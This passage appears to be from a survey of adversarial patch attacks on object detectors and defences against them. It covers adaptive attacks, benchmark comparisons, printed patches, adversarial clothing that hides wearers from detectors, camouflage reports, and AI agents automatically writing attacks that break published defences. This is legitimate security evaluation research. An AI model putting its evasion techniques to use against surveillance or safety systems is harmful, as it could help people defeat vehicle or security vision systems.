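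The attacker's choice of objective can decide whether a defence looks strong or weak. One of the ten detectors ran the classifier 30 times, with random parts switched off each time, and raised an alarm if the predictions varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the alarm-as-a-label objective, and the detector caught 60% of the attacks. The measure of variation used probabilities, which can range over several orders of magnitude, while the rest of the objective used raw scores, so no single weight could balance the two. They then dropped the variation term and optimised the image so that many copies of the classifier, each with random parts switched off, all gave the attacker's label, which keeps the variation too low to raise an alarm. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

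### Why so many evaluations were too weak

Several of the ten detectors had looked good mainly because their designers had tested them only on weak attacks. One, which used the output of the classifier's intermediate layers, detected 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack designed without regard to the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. An attack designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier defeated it completely.

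Another detector relied on a quirk of its dataset. It looked for unusual statistical components in images of handwritten digits. Attacked images contained them because the attacks happened to change a few border pixels, which are almost always pure black in clean digit images. In colour photographs, the difference between clean and attacked images disappeared. Patch detectors that rely on a property published patches happen to share could fail in the same way.

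Keeping the detector secret offers limited protection. Carlini and Wagner split a training set in half, trained a defended model on each half, and attacked one while knowing only the other. When the detector was built into the classifier, 98% of the attacks also worked on the model the attacker didn't know.

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found the same weakness in two early patch defences that clean the image before classifying it. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) darkens areas of sharp contrast, and Digital Watermarking erases the most influential region. They allowed patches only in the corners of the image, which weakens the attacker. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs.

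| Defence | Does the attack include the defence? | Patch 42 pixels wide | Patch 60 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | No | 78% | 71% |
| LGS | Yes | 14% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | No | 56% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | Yes | 13% | 5% |

Digital Watermarking was hard to attack with gradients because slightly changing a pixel usually leaves its mask exactly the same, so the computed gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around this. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces the masking step with a smooth substitute when computing how each pixel should change. Chiang and colleagues used the simplest substitute, which leaves the image as it is.

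LGS took even less work to break. Naseer and colleagues had reported that it resists BPDA, an adaptive attack. Chiang and colleagues broke it by computing gradients through the smoothing formula itself. The formula's thresholds block part of the gradient, but the rest was enough for the attack to succeed.

Adaptive tests had become common by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined how good they were by attacking thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, most of which had already been tested adaptively by their designers. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, using no new techniques and consistently simpler attacks than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

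A less obvious mistake was to optimise a loss that does not track the attack's success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can fail. Chen and colleagues' adaptive test of their consistency check seems to have this flaw, because the attack's objective left out the score that triggers the alarm.

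Tramèr and colleagues often defeated detectors by picking a clean image of another class and altering the attacked image until its values in an inner layer of the network matched those of the clean one. A detector that uses that layer, or anything computed from it, then has little basis for telling the two images apart.

### A patch designed to be inconspicuous

An attacker can also make a patch harder to detect in general, without targeting a particular detector. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, did this for object detectors by minimising

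$$L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{area}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{texture}}$$

The second term penalises the total area of the patch, and the third penalises texture that differs from the original image. The weights on both penalties increase as the attack proceeds, which pushes the patch to become smaller and less visible. The patch consists of up to ten rectangles, and the optimisation chooses the size, position and content of each.

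For each attack, Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on 500 attacked photographs and their 500 clean originals, then measured how often it could tell whether a new photograph had been attacked. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the target was the object detector YOLOv3, the network was right 75.0% of the time for the cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues and 62.5% for the new patch. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 87.5% and 73.1%. For a third model, SSD, the network's accuracy was only slightly lower for the new patch, at 76.6% compared with 78.4%.

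Small size alone does not explain this result. A rival attack on YOLOv3 placed seven patterns on the body that covered almost the same share of the person (5.7%, against 5.6%), but the network recognised that attack 85.3% of the time.

The network was trained on examples of the same patches used to test it, which favours the defender. The attack's objective had no term for evading the network, so an adaptive version could probably do better. The single accuracy figure does not show how many of the errors are false alarms. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at a false alarm rate of 1%, which would be a much better measure of whether the alarm is usable. All the tests were also digital, and faint texture may not survive printing.

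### Eleven defences on one benchmark

Zheng and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of patch defences for object detectors. They made 94 patches by combining 13 attack methods with 11 object detectors, then applied each patch to 1,000 photographs from two standard collections, producing 94,000 images. Most of the patches are for hiding attacks, and in the images with these patches, every labelled person carries one. They then tested nine empirical and two certified defences.

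All nine empirical defences erase what they find, so the scores measure how well an object detector works afterwards. For people, the eleven object detectors averaged an AP of 92.70 without a patch and 30.74 under hiding attacks. The last column below gives the lowest AP for any combination of patch and object detector in the main comparison.

| Defence | AP on clean images | Average AP under fixed attacks | Lowest AP |
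|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |

(Zmask, which is new here, looks for unusually strong activity inside the network.)

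Every defence helps on average. But an attacker can try several published patches and keep the one that works best, so the lowest score is more relevant than the average, even before anyone designs an adaptive attack. NutNet and PAD differ by less than half a point on average but by almost 15 points in their lowest scores. Even the lowest scores, in the last column, may overstate robustness, since in a separate test of patch shapes, a rectangular pattern designed for a cloak reduced AP to 4.17 with SAC in place.

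A defence can also lower an object detector's score under attack. YOLOv7, the strongest undefended object detector, averaged 65.14 under attack without a defence, 63.66 with NutNet and 56.53 with DIFFender. Both defences erase parts of the image that are not patches, which does more harm when the object detector already resists most of the attacks.

Most of these defences also worked against an appearing attack that created phantom people. PAD and NutNet eliminated the phantom people entirely on all six object detectors tested. Ad-YOLO did worse than no defence on five of the six. It detects people as well as patches, and it classified the patch as a person.

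#### The best patch finder was not the best defence

Zheng and colleagues measured how accurately each defence locates patches by dividing the area where its mask overlaps the true patch by the total area the two cover. NAPGuard scored far higher than the others. Attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, although its score was only average.

For example, suppose a patch covers 100 pixels, and a defence erases the whole patch and 300 pixels of background. Its location score is 100/400, or 25%, but the patch is gone, and the object detector may work well without that background. Another defence might erase 80 of the patch's pixels and nothing else. It would score 80%, but the remaining 20 pixels might still hide the person.

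NutNet leads NAPGuard by only about 0.6 points in average AP, so the order of the top two means little. The weak relationship between location score and AP is more convincing evidence. Against the AdvPatch attack, NAPGuard had a location score of 65.18 and an AP of 74.36, while NutNet had a location score of 20.80 and almost the same AP, 72.32.

For a detector that raises an alarm, the exact outline of the patch matters even less, but mistakes on clean images matter more. Zheng and colleagues do not report false alarm rates, though these can be roughly inferred from their scores on clean images. NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO and SAC hardly change AP on clean images, so they probably mark little there, or at least little of importance. NutNet and LGS tend to mistake background for patches. NAPGuard might therefore make a better alarm than NutNet, although NutNet is slightly better at repair.

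#### Patches that look natural

Two of the attacks produce patches that look like pictures of dogs, and most defences barely respond to them. SAC changed AP under these two attacks by less than 0.2 points, and its masks hardly overlapped the patches.

These patches are also weak. Without any defence, AP was 73.48 under GNAP and 71.23 under DM-NAP, compared with 36.57 under T-SEA, a conventional attack. GNAP and DM-NAP lower AP so little that a defence can't restore much. Zheng and colleagues report detailed results for six defences against five attacks, and a conventional patch caused the lowest AP for every defence. SAC finds T-SEA patches fairly often and never seems to find GNAP, but an attacker facing SAC would still do more damage with T-SEA, which leaves an AP of 48.79, than with GNAP, which leaves 73.47.

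If the defender stops the system whenever a patch is detected, a conventional patch that is detected achieves nothing, but a natural-looking patch, such as a dog picture, that lowers AP by about 20 points undetected still does some harm. Natural-looking patches are therefore a greater problem for detection than for erasure.

Earlier researchers thought natural-looking patches were hard to detect because their fine detail blended in with the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of natural-looking and conventional patches and found little difference, but the overall distributions did differ. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the conventional patches mostly resembled one another, and the dog pictures were far from them. A defence trained on conventional patches has therefore not learned what the dog pictures look like.

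This explanation suggests training on more varied patches. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their own collection, AP rose by 15.09 points on average. Against the cloak pattern, which they had kept out of the training set, SAC improved from 4.17 to 71.29, but Ad-YOLO only from 18.29 to 22.36. These gains are against fixed patches, however, and an attacker can optimise a new patch against the retrained network just as easily as against the old one.

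#### Printed patches

The physical test used 30 printed patches and 540 phone-camera frames, taken at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and at angles up to 90° to either side. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60 to 85. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30° of straight ahead, where a patch is most visible and an attacker would most want it to work.

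Defences that did well on digital images generally did well here too, except PAD, which fell behind many of the others because it tended to misidentify people as patches and erase them. The test used only 18 frames per patch, spread over many combinations of distance, light and angle, and the patches were not adaptive, so it is weak evidence of how a defence would rank against a determined attacker.

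#### Certified defences

Zheng and colleagues also compared the nine defences with DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. ObjectSeeker runs an object detector on many masked versions of the image and is provably robust to certain hiding attacks. Against a single T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, NutNet reached an AP of 87.42, NAPGuard 87.37 and PAD 86.57. ObjectSeeker reached 69.16 and DetectorGuard 68.50, about the same as Jedi and DIFFender.

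The test used one fixed attack, so it doesn't show that the empirical defences are safer. A certificate also covers attacks nobody has tried. A fair comparison would compare the certified share of objects with the performance NutNet or PAD retains under the best adaptive attack, but nobody knows that figure. DetectorGuard's result is especially hard to interpret because AP does not count its alarms.

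To provide its guarantee, the certified defence ObjectSeeker has to consider every possible patch location, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. With three patches, PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet all stayed above 80, but Zheng and colleagues gave no results for either certified defence.

### Do PAD and DIFFender resist adaptive attacks?

Zheng and colleagues then tested the empirical defences against adaptive attacks and concluded that such attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. SAC was easy to bypass, and LGS failed against smoother patches. PAD was largely unaffected, DIFFender resisted the attacks better than NutNet, and Jedi and Zmask also did relatively well.

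Their explanation for PAD is that it relies on SAM, a large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to obtain. DIFFender uses a diffusion model with random steps, so each run gives a slightly different gradient. Both make it harder to optimise a patch, but neither shows that no effective patch exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 paper that introduced BPDA, warned about this problem, and Tramèr and colleagues note that many earlier evaluations failed because the loss was hard to optimise.

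The result is weaker still because of how Zheng and colleagues attacked PAD, which they describe in their supplement. They required the patch to match its surroundings in meaning and appearance, on the theory that PAD would then overlook it, and did not optimise through the defence. This severe restriction may well have weakened the attack more than evading PAD requires. The attack could have failed because of its objective, as Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the randomised detector did.

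An attacker could try BPDA against PAD. SAM is itself a neural network trained with gradients, so the steps that block gradients are probably the later ones that turn its output into separate masks, and BPDA was designed for such steps. An attacker could also use a method that needs no gradients and only observes the output. The main practical obstacle may be PAD's running time of about 30 seconds per image, which also makes it impractical for a car. At that speed, 1,000 optimisation steps on a single image would take more than eight hours, and a patch meant to work on many images would take far longer. This may discourage researchers who want to test eleven defences, but an attacker with a few graphics processors could manage it.

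The standard way to attack a randomised defence like DIFFender is to average the gradient over many runs, the same idea used to make a patch work from different camera angles. Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attack from DIFFender's own paper, but rebuilt part of the defence because the published code was incomplete. DIFFender had the lowest average AP of the nine defences against fixed attacks, so an adaptive attack had less protection to remove.

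Randomness can still make attacks harder. The randomised detector was the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken, because on colour photographs the attacker had to make changes about five times as large, though these were still invisible to a person. It is unclear how this carries over to patches, since a patch attacker can already change the pixels without limit and would have to compensate for the randomness in some other way, perhaps with a larger patch.

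The argument for Jedi and Zmask is better. Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch without the high entropy or strong internal activity these defences look for is also a worse attack. If so, a better optimiser will not help the attacker much. But the adaptive attacks on Jedi, Zmask, SAC and NutNet again came from the papers that proposed those defences. Zheng and colleagues designed their own attacks only for Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard, LGS and PAD. Since Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had mostly passed their own designers' tests, the good results for PAD, DIFFender, Jedi and Zmask should be treated as provisional. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports a further problem in its title, that one physical attack can defeat several defences at once.

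### Attacks written by AI systems

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tailored to it. This helps explain why so many detectors have never been tested against a good one. An expert has to read the paper, get the code running, find the defence's weak point and design an attack objective, and researchers get little credit for breaking a single defence.

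AI agents can now do some of this tailoring. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models, given the description and code of a published defence, can write a program that produces images to defeat it. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of a second set rewritten as clean teaching exercises. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model named in the paper's summary, broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke almost as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

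The difference between the two sets suggests that much of the difficulty comes from untidy research code. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code but could run the defences from only 46, because most of the code still failed after a few hours of work. A detector can therefore go unchallenged for years simply because its code is broken or missing.

The collection consists mainly of defences against small changes to the whole image, so these figures are not direct evidence about patch detectors. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a successful attack on their version of a defence does not show that the best version would fail. But the figures date from 2025 and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so 37% is probably well below what agents can do today. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than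 30 existing methods, and argues that every new defence should at least be tested against such automated attacks.

Automated attacks remove much of the excuse for not testing patch detectors. PatchBlock, AD2 and Kumar and Agarwal's classifier all appeared in 2026 without an adaptive test, and an attacker may no longer need much expertise to defeat them. Surviving an automated attack would be useful evidence, but a detector that does so may still fail against a human attacker. In early tests, giving the agents a published attack on the defence did not significantly improve their success rate.

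## What happens when the attack is printed and put in front of a camera?

In most of the adaptive attacks described so far, the attacker edited an image file and could set every pixel of the patch exactly. An attacker who prints the patch loses much of that control but gains some options that a small square in an image file does not offer.

### What the attacker loses and gains

A printer cannot reproduce every colour, a camera adds blur, and light and viewing angle keep changing. A printed pattern also cannot change during the encounter, as it could in the simulated attack on PercepGuard. Attackers allow for these conditions when they optimise the patch, but *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that doing so always weakens the attack to some degree.

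At a distance, the camera loses most of a printed patch's fine detail, because any detail smaller than a pixel is lost. Suppose a camera has a 60° field of view and the software shrinks its picture to 416 pixels across, a common input size for object detectors. A 40 cm wide patch then spans about 48 pixels at 3 metres, 14 at 10 metres and 5 at 30 metres.

A physical attacker can cover any surface they can paint or wear, choose the object and where it stands, and take months to prepare. They can print twenty candidates, film them all and keep the one that works best. Certified detection assumes a maximum patch size, but nothing stops an attacker on the street from using a larger patch.

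Attackers also tend to use bold patterns so that the attack still works when captured by a camera, which might make physical attacks easier to detect than digital ones. A collection of photographs from 2019 allows a partial test of this idea.

### Printed patches in ordinary photographs

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) made 60 patches for appearing attacks, which cause an object detector to report something that isn't there. The patches were designed for ten kinds of object, such as an apple or a suitcase, and for three detectors, and were printed about 25 cm wide. Twenty volunteers photographed them in public places with their phones, at whatever distance and angle they liked. They took 1,011 photographs, in which the patch usually fills about 2% of the picture.

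The table shows how often a patch fooled the object detector it was made for, first when pasted into image files and then in the photographs. "Any object" means the detector reported something at the patch's position, whether or not it was the object the attacker wanted.

| Object detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
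|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |

Much of the drop probably comes from the size of the patches rather than from printing. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while nearly all the photographed ones filled less than 10%. Among patches below 10%, those made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object in 7% of the digital images and 15% of the photographs, so printing does not seem to have weakened them. In the eleven photographs where a Faster R-CNN patch filled more than 10% of the picture, it worked every time. The sample is small, but it fits the digital results, where larger patches also did much better.

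The "any object" figures are harder to interpret. In the digital images, the object detectors often reported kites when the patch was square and doughnuts when it was round, so they were partly responding to a brightly coloured shape. An ordinary poster might have had some of the same effect, but Braunegg and colleagues did not photograph any for comparison.

They also tested whether a network could find the patches. An object detector trained on photographs with digitally pasted patches found the printed ones with an AP of 94.3, but a version trained on squares and circles of random noise reached 93.6. The network had apparently learned to find colourful, busy shapes, and most of its confident false alarms were colourful, highly textured objects. Another method, which needed no examples of patches, flagged areas that a network trained on ordinary images could not reconstruct well. This also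 worked, except that foliage caused false alarms.

Patches bold enough to still work when photographed were easy to find in these photographs, but none of them had to evade a detector. Braunegg and colleagues expected that an attacker could probably evade the patch finder, either by having access to it or by making patches with more natural colours and textures.

### How far away a patch works

Published physical tests often take place at close range. The patch by Yan and colleagues, which targets several stages of an object detector at once, worked best when the wearer stood 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera. *DOEPatch* (2023) compared several patches at 2 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10 metres. The patches were less effective at the middle distance, and all failed at the longest because they were too small and blurred. Zheng and colleagues saw the same trend in their benchmark's physical test.

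A patch that works only within a few metres is not much of a threat to a surveillance camera on a tall pole or a car approaching at speed. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) describes a patch designed to work at a wider range of distances. Its parts resemble the whole. From far away, the camera still captures the coarse pattern. Close up, part of the patch may fall outside the picture, but the visible part contains a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The optimisation also simulates the blur that distance causes. The patch had a high success rate against several object detectors in digital tests, and physical tests supported its robustness to changes in light, motion and angle.

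A defender who wants to know from where a given patch works would normally have to film it from many positions. *AdvScene* (2026) replaces most of that filming with a 3D reconstruction of a real scene, built from photographs. It attaches one fixed patch to an object in the reconstruction and varies the distance, angle and camera position, which a real attacker cannot fully control.

The simplest way to extend the range is to make the pattern larger, and this also turns out to defeat some defences.

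### Why patch size matters

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Wei Zhang, Zhanhao Hu and colleagues first measured the effect of size on Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), the defence that limits how strongly any one region of the image can influence the model. They pasted square patches onto photographs of people and ran Faster R-CNN with and without FNC. The edge of each patch had length

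$$l = 0.2\,\kappa\,d$$

where $d$ is the diagonal of the box around the person and $\kappa=1$ gives the size that earlier researchers had used. For someone whose box is 1.8 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide, $d$ is about 1.9 metres. The usual patch is then 38 cm wide. At $\kappa=1.5$ it is 57 cm wide, with 2.25 times the area.

At the usual size, the patch lowered the undefended model's AP to 37.30. With FNC, AP stayed above 53 even when the attacker optimised the patch against the defence. As the patches grew, AP with FNC stayed above 60 against those made without regard to the defence. Against adaptive patches, FNC's benefit shrank quickly, and at $\kappa=1.5$ the model with FNC did no better than the model without it. This is probably because FNC limits how much each region can contribute but not how many regions the patch covers.

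This result is a problem for anyone relying on published tests, because most of them use only one patch size. Even an adaptive test like the one FNC's designers ran can miss this weakness.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

Few people would carry around a board wider than their own body, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved the pattern onto clothes. They optimised it on a 3D model of a dressed person. At each step, a program rendered the person from a range of angles, placed the result in front of one of 376 background photographs, ran the object detector, and adjusted the texture's pixels to make the detector miss the person. The program also bent the texture at random to imitate the way cloth deforms, and shifted it slightly because a shirt sits differently on different people. A smoothness term penalised detail too fine to survive printing.

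The researchers made four outfits, each a printed shirt and trousers. One targeted Faster R-CNN without a defence, one the same model with FNC, and one an adversarially trained version. They optimised the fourth against all three models together.

Two people wore the clothes and turned in circles while a camera filmed them. An attack counted as successful if the object detector drew no "person" box that had a confidence above 0.5 and matched the person's true position. A box matched if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the two boxes' combined area. This criterion favors the attacker, because a confident box around only the legs would count as a successful attack, even though a car that received it might still brake.

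The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each outfit. Two of the defences are new here. IDBD looks for areas with both high entropy and sharp contrast, and UDF adds a trained frame to the image.

| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended model | Clothes made for the adversarially trained model | Clothes made for FNC | Clothes made for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
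| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |

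The outfit in the last column succeeded at least 64.84% of the time against every defence, including seven that weren't used to design it. An attacker may therefore be able to succeed without knowing which defence is running. When the wearer faced the camera from 4 metres away, the outfit's success rate was above 80% against all nine defences. The defences did best when the wearer was filmed from the side, where less of the pattern is visible.

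SAC and NAPGuard scored exactly the same as no defence with all four outfits, although none of the outfits targeted them. Both use a network trained to locate patches, and they evidently removed nothing from these clothes that affected the results. An alarm based on either network would probably not have gone off either. In digital tests, SAC also made detection worse when the clothes were harmless. Clothes with a random texture hardly affected the undefended object detector, which had an AP of 88.52, but SAC lowered this to 48.46, presumably by erasing parts of the people wearing them.

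The attack's success against the adversarially trained model depended heavily on which model the clothes were designed to fool. Clothes made for the undefended model fooled the adversarially trained one only 5.47% of the time, and testing only those would have made the defence look excellent. Clothes made for the adversarially trained model fooled it 76.56% of the time, but they were less effective against the undefended model (67.97%, down from 96.09%). Optimising against all three models together recovered most of that lost effectiveness.

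Digital tests did not predict the physical ranking well. Against the outfit made for all three models, Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences in the digital test, though only 17.24, but came fifth in the physical test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that Jedi's better digital result depended on flaws in the rendering. Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, and a rendered shirt may well differ in entropy from a filmed one.

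#### How far the result goes

The physical evidence is narrower than the table suggests. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that each figure is based on 128 frames, or 64 per person. Neighbouring video frames are similar, so they contain less information than 128 separate photographs would. Both wearers were between 178 and 188 cm tall. The physical tests used only Faster R-CNN. FCOS, the study's other object detector, was tested only digitally, where the clothes reduced AP to below 7 with every defence. These limits cast little doubt on the main result, because the gap between 5% and 77% for the same model is far too large to be caused by a few unusual frames, but they make the ranking of the defences unreliable.

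Only adversarial training and FNC were tested with attacks optimised against them. The other seven defences were tested with clothes designed to beat a different defence, so an attacker who targeted them directly would probably succeed even more often.

All nine defences try to help the object detector find the person despite the adversarial clothes. Raising an alarm is easier, because it only requires noticing the clothes, which the researchers didn't try to make look natural. A high ASR against Jedi or LGS therefore doesn't show that these methods flagged nothing suspicious. They may have marked much of the shirt even though the object detector still missed the person, and those marks could have been enough to detect the attack. Nobody has published how often these methods flag the clothes, and that figure would need to be reported with a false alarm rate for people in ordinary patterned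 clothes.

### Signs in front of commercial cars

Anyone can download Faster R-CNN, a research model, but a commercial car uses a camera, model and software that the attacker has never seen. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs (2019)* reported altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. But when Wang and colleagues tried three published hiding attacks on commercial cars, only two of 30 combinations succeeded, and both hid the stop sign from the same car model.

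Judging by the two successes, published success rates are a poor guide to whether an attack will work on a car. One used the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had a reported success rate of just 18.9% on unfamiliar models. The other used the method of Zhao and colleagues, with a reported rate of 46.1%. The remaining attack had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car. Even the car that missed the stop sign read the speed limit sign correctly under all the attacks.

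Wang and colleagues also calculated how much a car's memory for signs hinders hiding attacks and helps appearing attacks. Let $f_j$ be the chance that the attack works at moment $j$, out of $m$ moments at which the car could register the sign. The success rates against the whole car are then

$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad \text{appearing} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With five moments and a 50% chance at each, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack 96.9%.

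The researchers, who had full access to the target models, then printed the attacks and tested them outdoors at distances up to 30 metres. Stickers made with the method of Eykholt and colleagues hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The low rate at that distance brought the estimated success rate against a car with memory down to 6.6%. The success rate of the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, while their appearing attack reached 87.6%.

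The true rates for hiding may be somewhat higher than multiplying the chances suggests, because multiplying treats the moments as independent. They probably aren't, since a sticker that works at 12 metres will usually work at 11. Memory also doesn't explain which cars resisted. The one car without memory withstood all six versions of the attack on its stop sign recognition, while the car that two attacks fooled had memory. Differences between the cars' models, which their makers do not publish, must also matter.

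The same arithmetic applies to a detector that checks every frame, because one alarm is enough to expose an attack. A detector that catches a patch half the time would catch it at least once in five independent checks 96.9% of the time. But a 5% chance of a false alarm per check would also grow to about 23% over five. A fixed printed pattern that evades the detector at every distance can remove the advantage of repeated checks, so the benefit depends on how much the view changes between frames.

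### Use outside research

News reports from 2024 to 2026 describe people using patterns against machine vision for their own purposes, but the reports are better evidence of what those people intended and demonstrated than of what effect the patterns had.

The clearest example of an optimised pattern is a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert. He started from a random pattern and changed it step by step to lower the confidence score that YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, gives when it detects a person. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes holding the shirt in front of himself and watching the "PERSON" box around him vanish from the screen. That test used Weckert's own camera. He made the shirt in response to police cameras at a Berlin subway stop, but he does not claim that it works on them because the police will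 not say which model those cameras use.

In the United States, these attacks often target the network of roadside cameras run by the company Flock. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) reports that security researcher Bill Swearingen designs adversarial patterns for clothing and car wraps that can hinder some surveillance algorithms. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that other people are trying methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns.

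The military examples are less closely related to adversarial patches. In spring 2026, photographs showed Russian army trucks with white stripes or swirls painted over their dark green. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, infers that the paint is meant to confuse Ukrainian drones that use machine vision, and Russian military bloggers gave the same explanation. There is no sign that anyone optimised the stripes against a model. They may work because the trucks no longer resemble the images a model has learned from, as Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas argues in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026).

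It is not known whether the zebra camouflage on Russian trucks works. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reports that one Russian blogger thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms. Paint also does little against a thermal camera. Russian crews had earlier laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on it. She was speaking about models in general and did not describe a weapon that had missed.

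Newdick points out that a drone could also be trained to detect the stripes themselves, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted by Modern Ghana, warns that a system trained too aggressively on the pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. In a weapon, that false alarm could kill someone. Moore was concerned about speed, because if retraining a model takes six months, the other side can put something new on the wings the next day.

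None of these reports documents an optimised patch that defeated a police camera, a car or a weapon in actual use. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful hiding attack leaves a recording in which the software found nobody, and it goes unreported unless someone looks at the footage.

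## Does robust classification do better against the same patches?

If robust classification works, nobody needs to decide what the car should do after an alarm. Researchers have pursued it mainly by training models on attacked images, which has produced some of the best test results against patterned clothes, and by masking parts of the image, which allows proofs of robustness.

### Training on attacked images

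In adversarial training, a simulated attacker alters each training image to make the model err, and the model then learns from the altered image with the correct label. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $L$ its error on an image $x$ with label $y$. The defender looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximization simulates the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. The model learns to withstand the kinds of change $\delta$ used in the simulated attack, but may remain vulnerable to others.

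Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, train object detectors on patches and faint noise at the same time:

$$\delta = P\odot\delta_p+\delta_g$$

Here $P$ marks the patch regions. The patch part $\delta_p$ can shift each colour value by up to 64 steps out of 255, and the noise $\delta_g$, which covers the whole image, by up to 4. The simulated attacker places the patches as follows:

1. Attack each labelled object with a probability of 50%, so that the model keeps seeing clean objects too.
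2. Put a square at a random position near the middle of the object's box. With a fixed position, the model could learn to find the box from the patch.
3. Cut the square into 8 × 8 tiles, compute how strongly each tile affects the model's error, and keep the half with the strongest effect.

The square's edge is about 0.28 times the diagonal of the box. Half of its area equals the area of a square with an edge of 0.2 times the diagonal, the usual size in tests of the cardboard patch.

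Earlier methods of patch training searched for the best position by trial and error, one object at a time. With ten objects in an image, ten attack steps and four candidate positions, one of these methods would need 10 × 10 × (1 + 4) = 500 passes through the network per training step. PBCAT needs one, because the same backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. Li and colleagues used it to train Faster R-CNN in 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training with whole-image noise alone. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one. But PBCAT starts from a network already hardened on ImageNet, and no such network was available for the YOLO family, so they did not test the method on those models.

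The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people. The attacker had full access to each defence and optimised against it. AdvTexture covers clothes with a repeating adversarial pattern, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like camouflage.

| Defence | No attack | Cardboard patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
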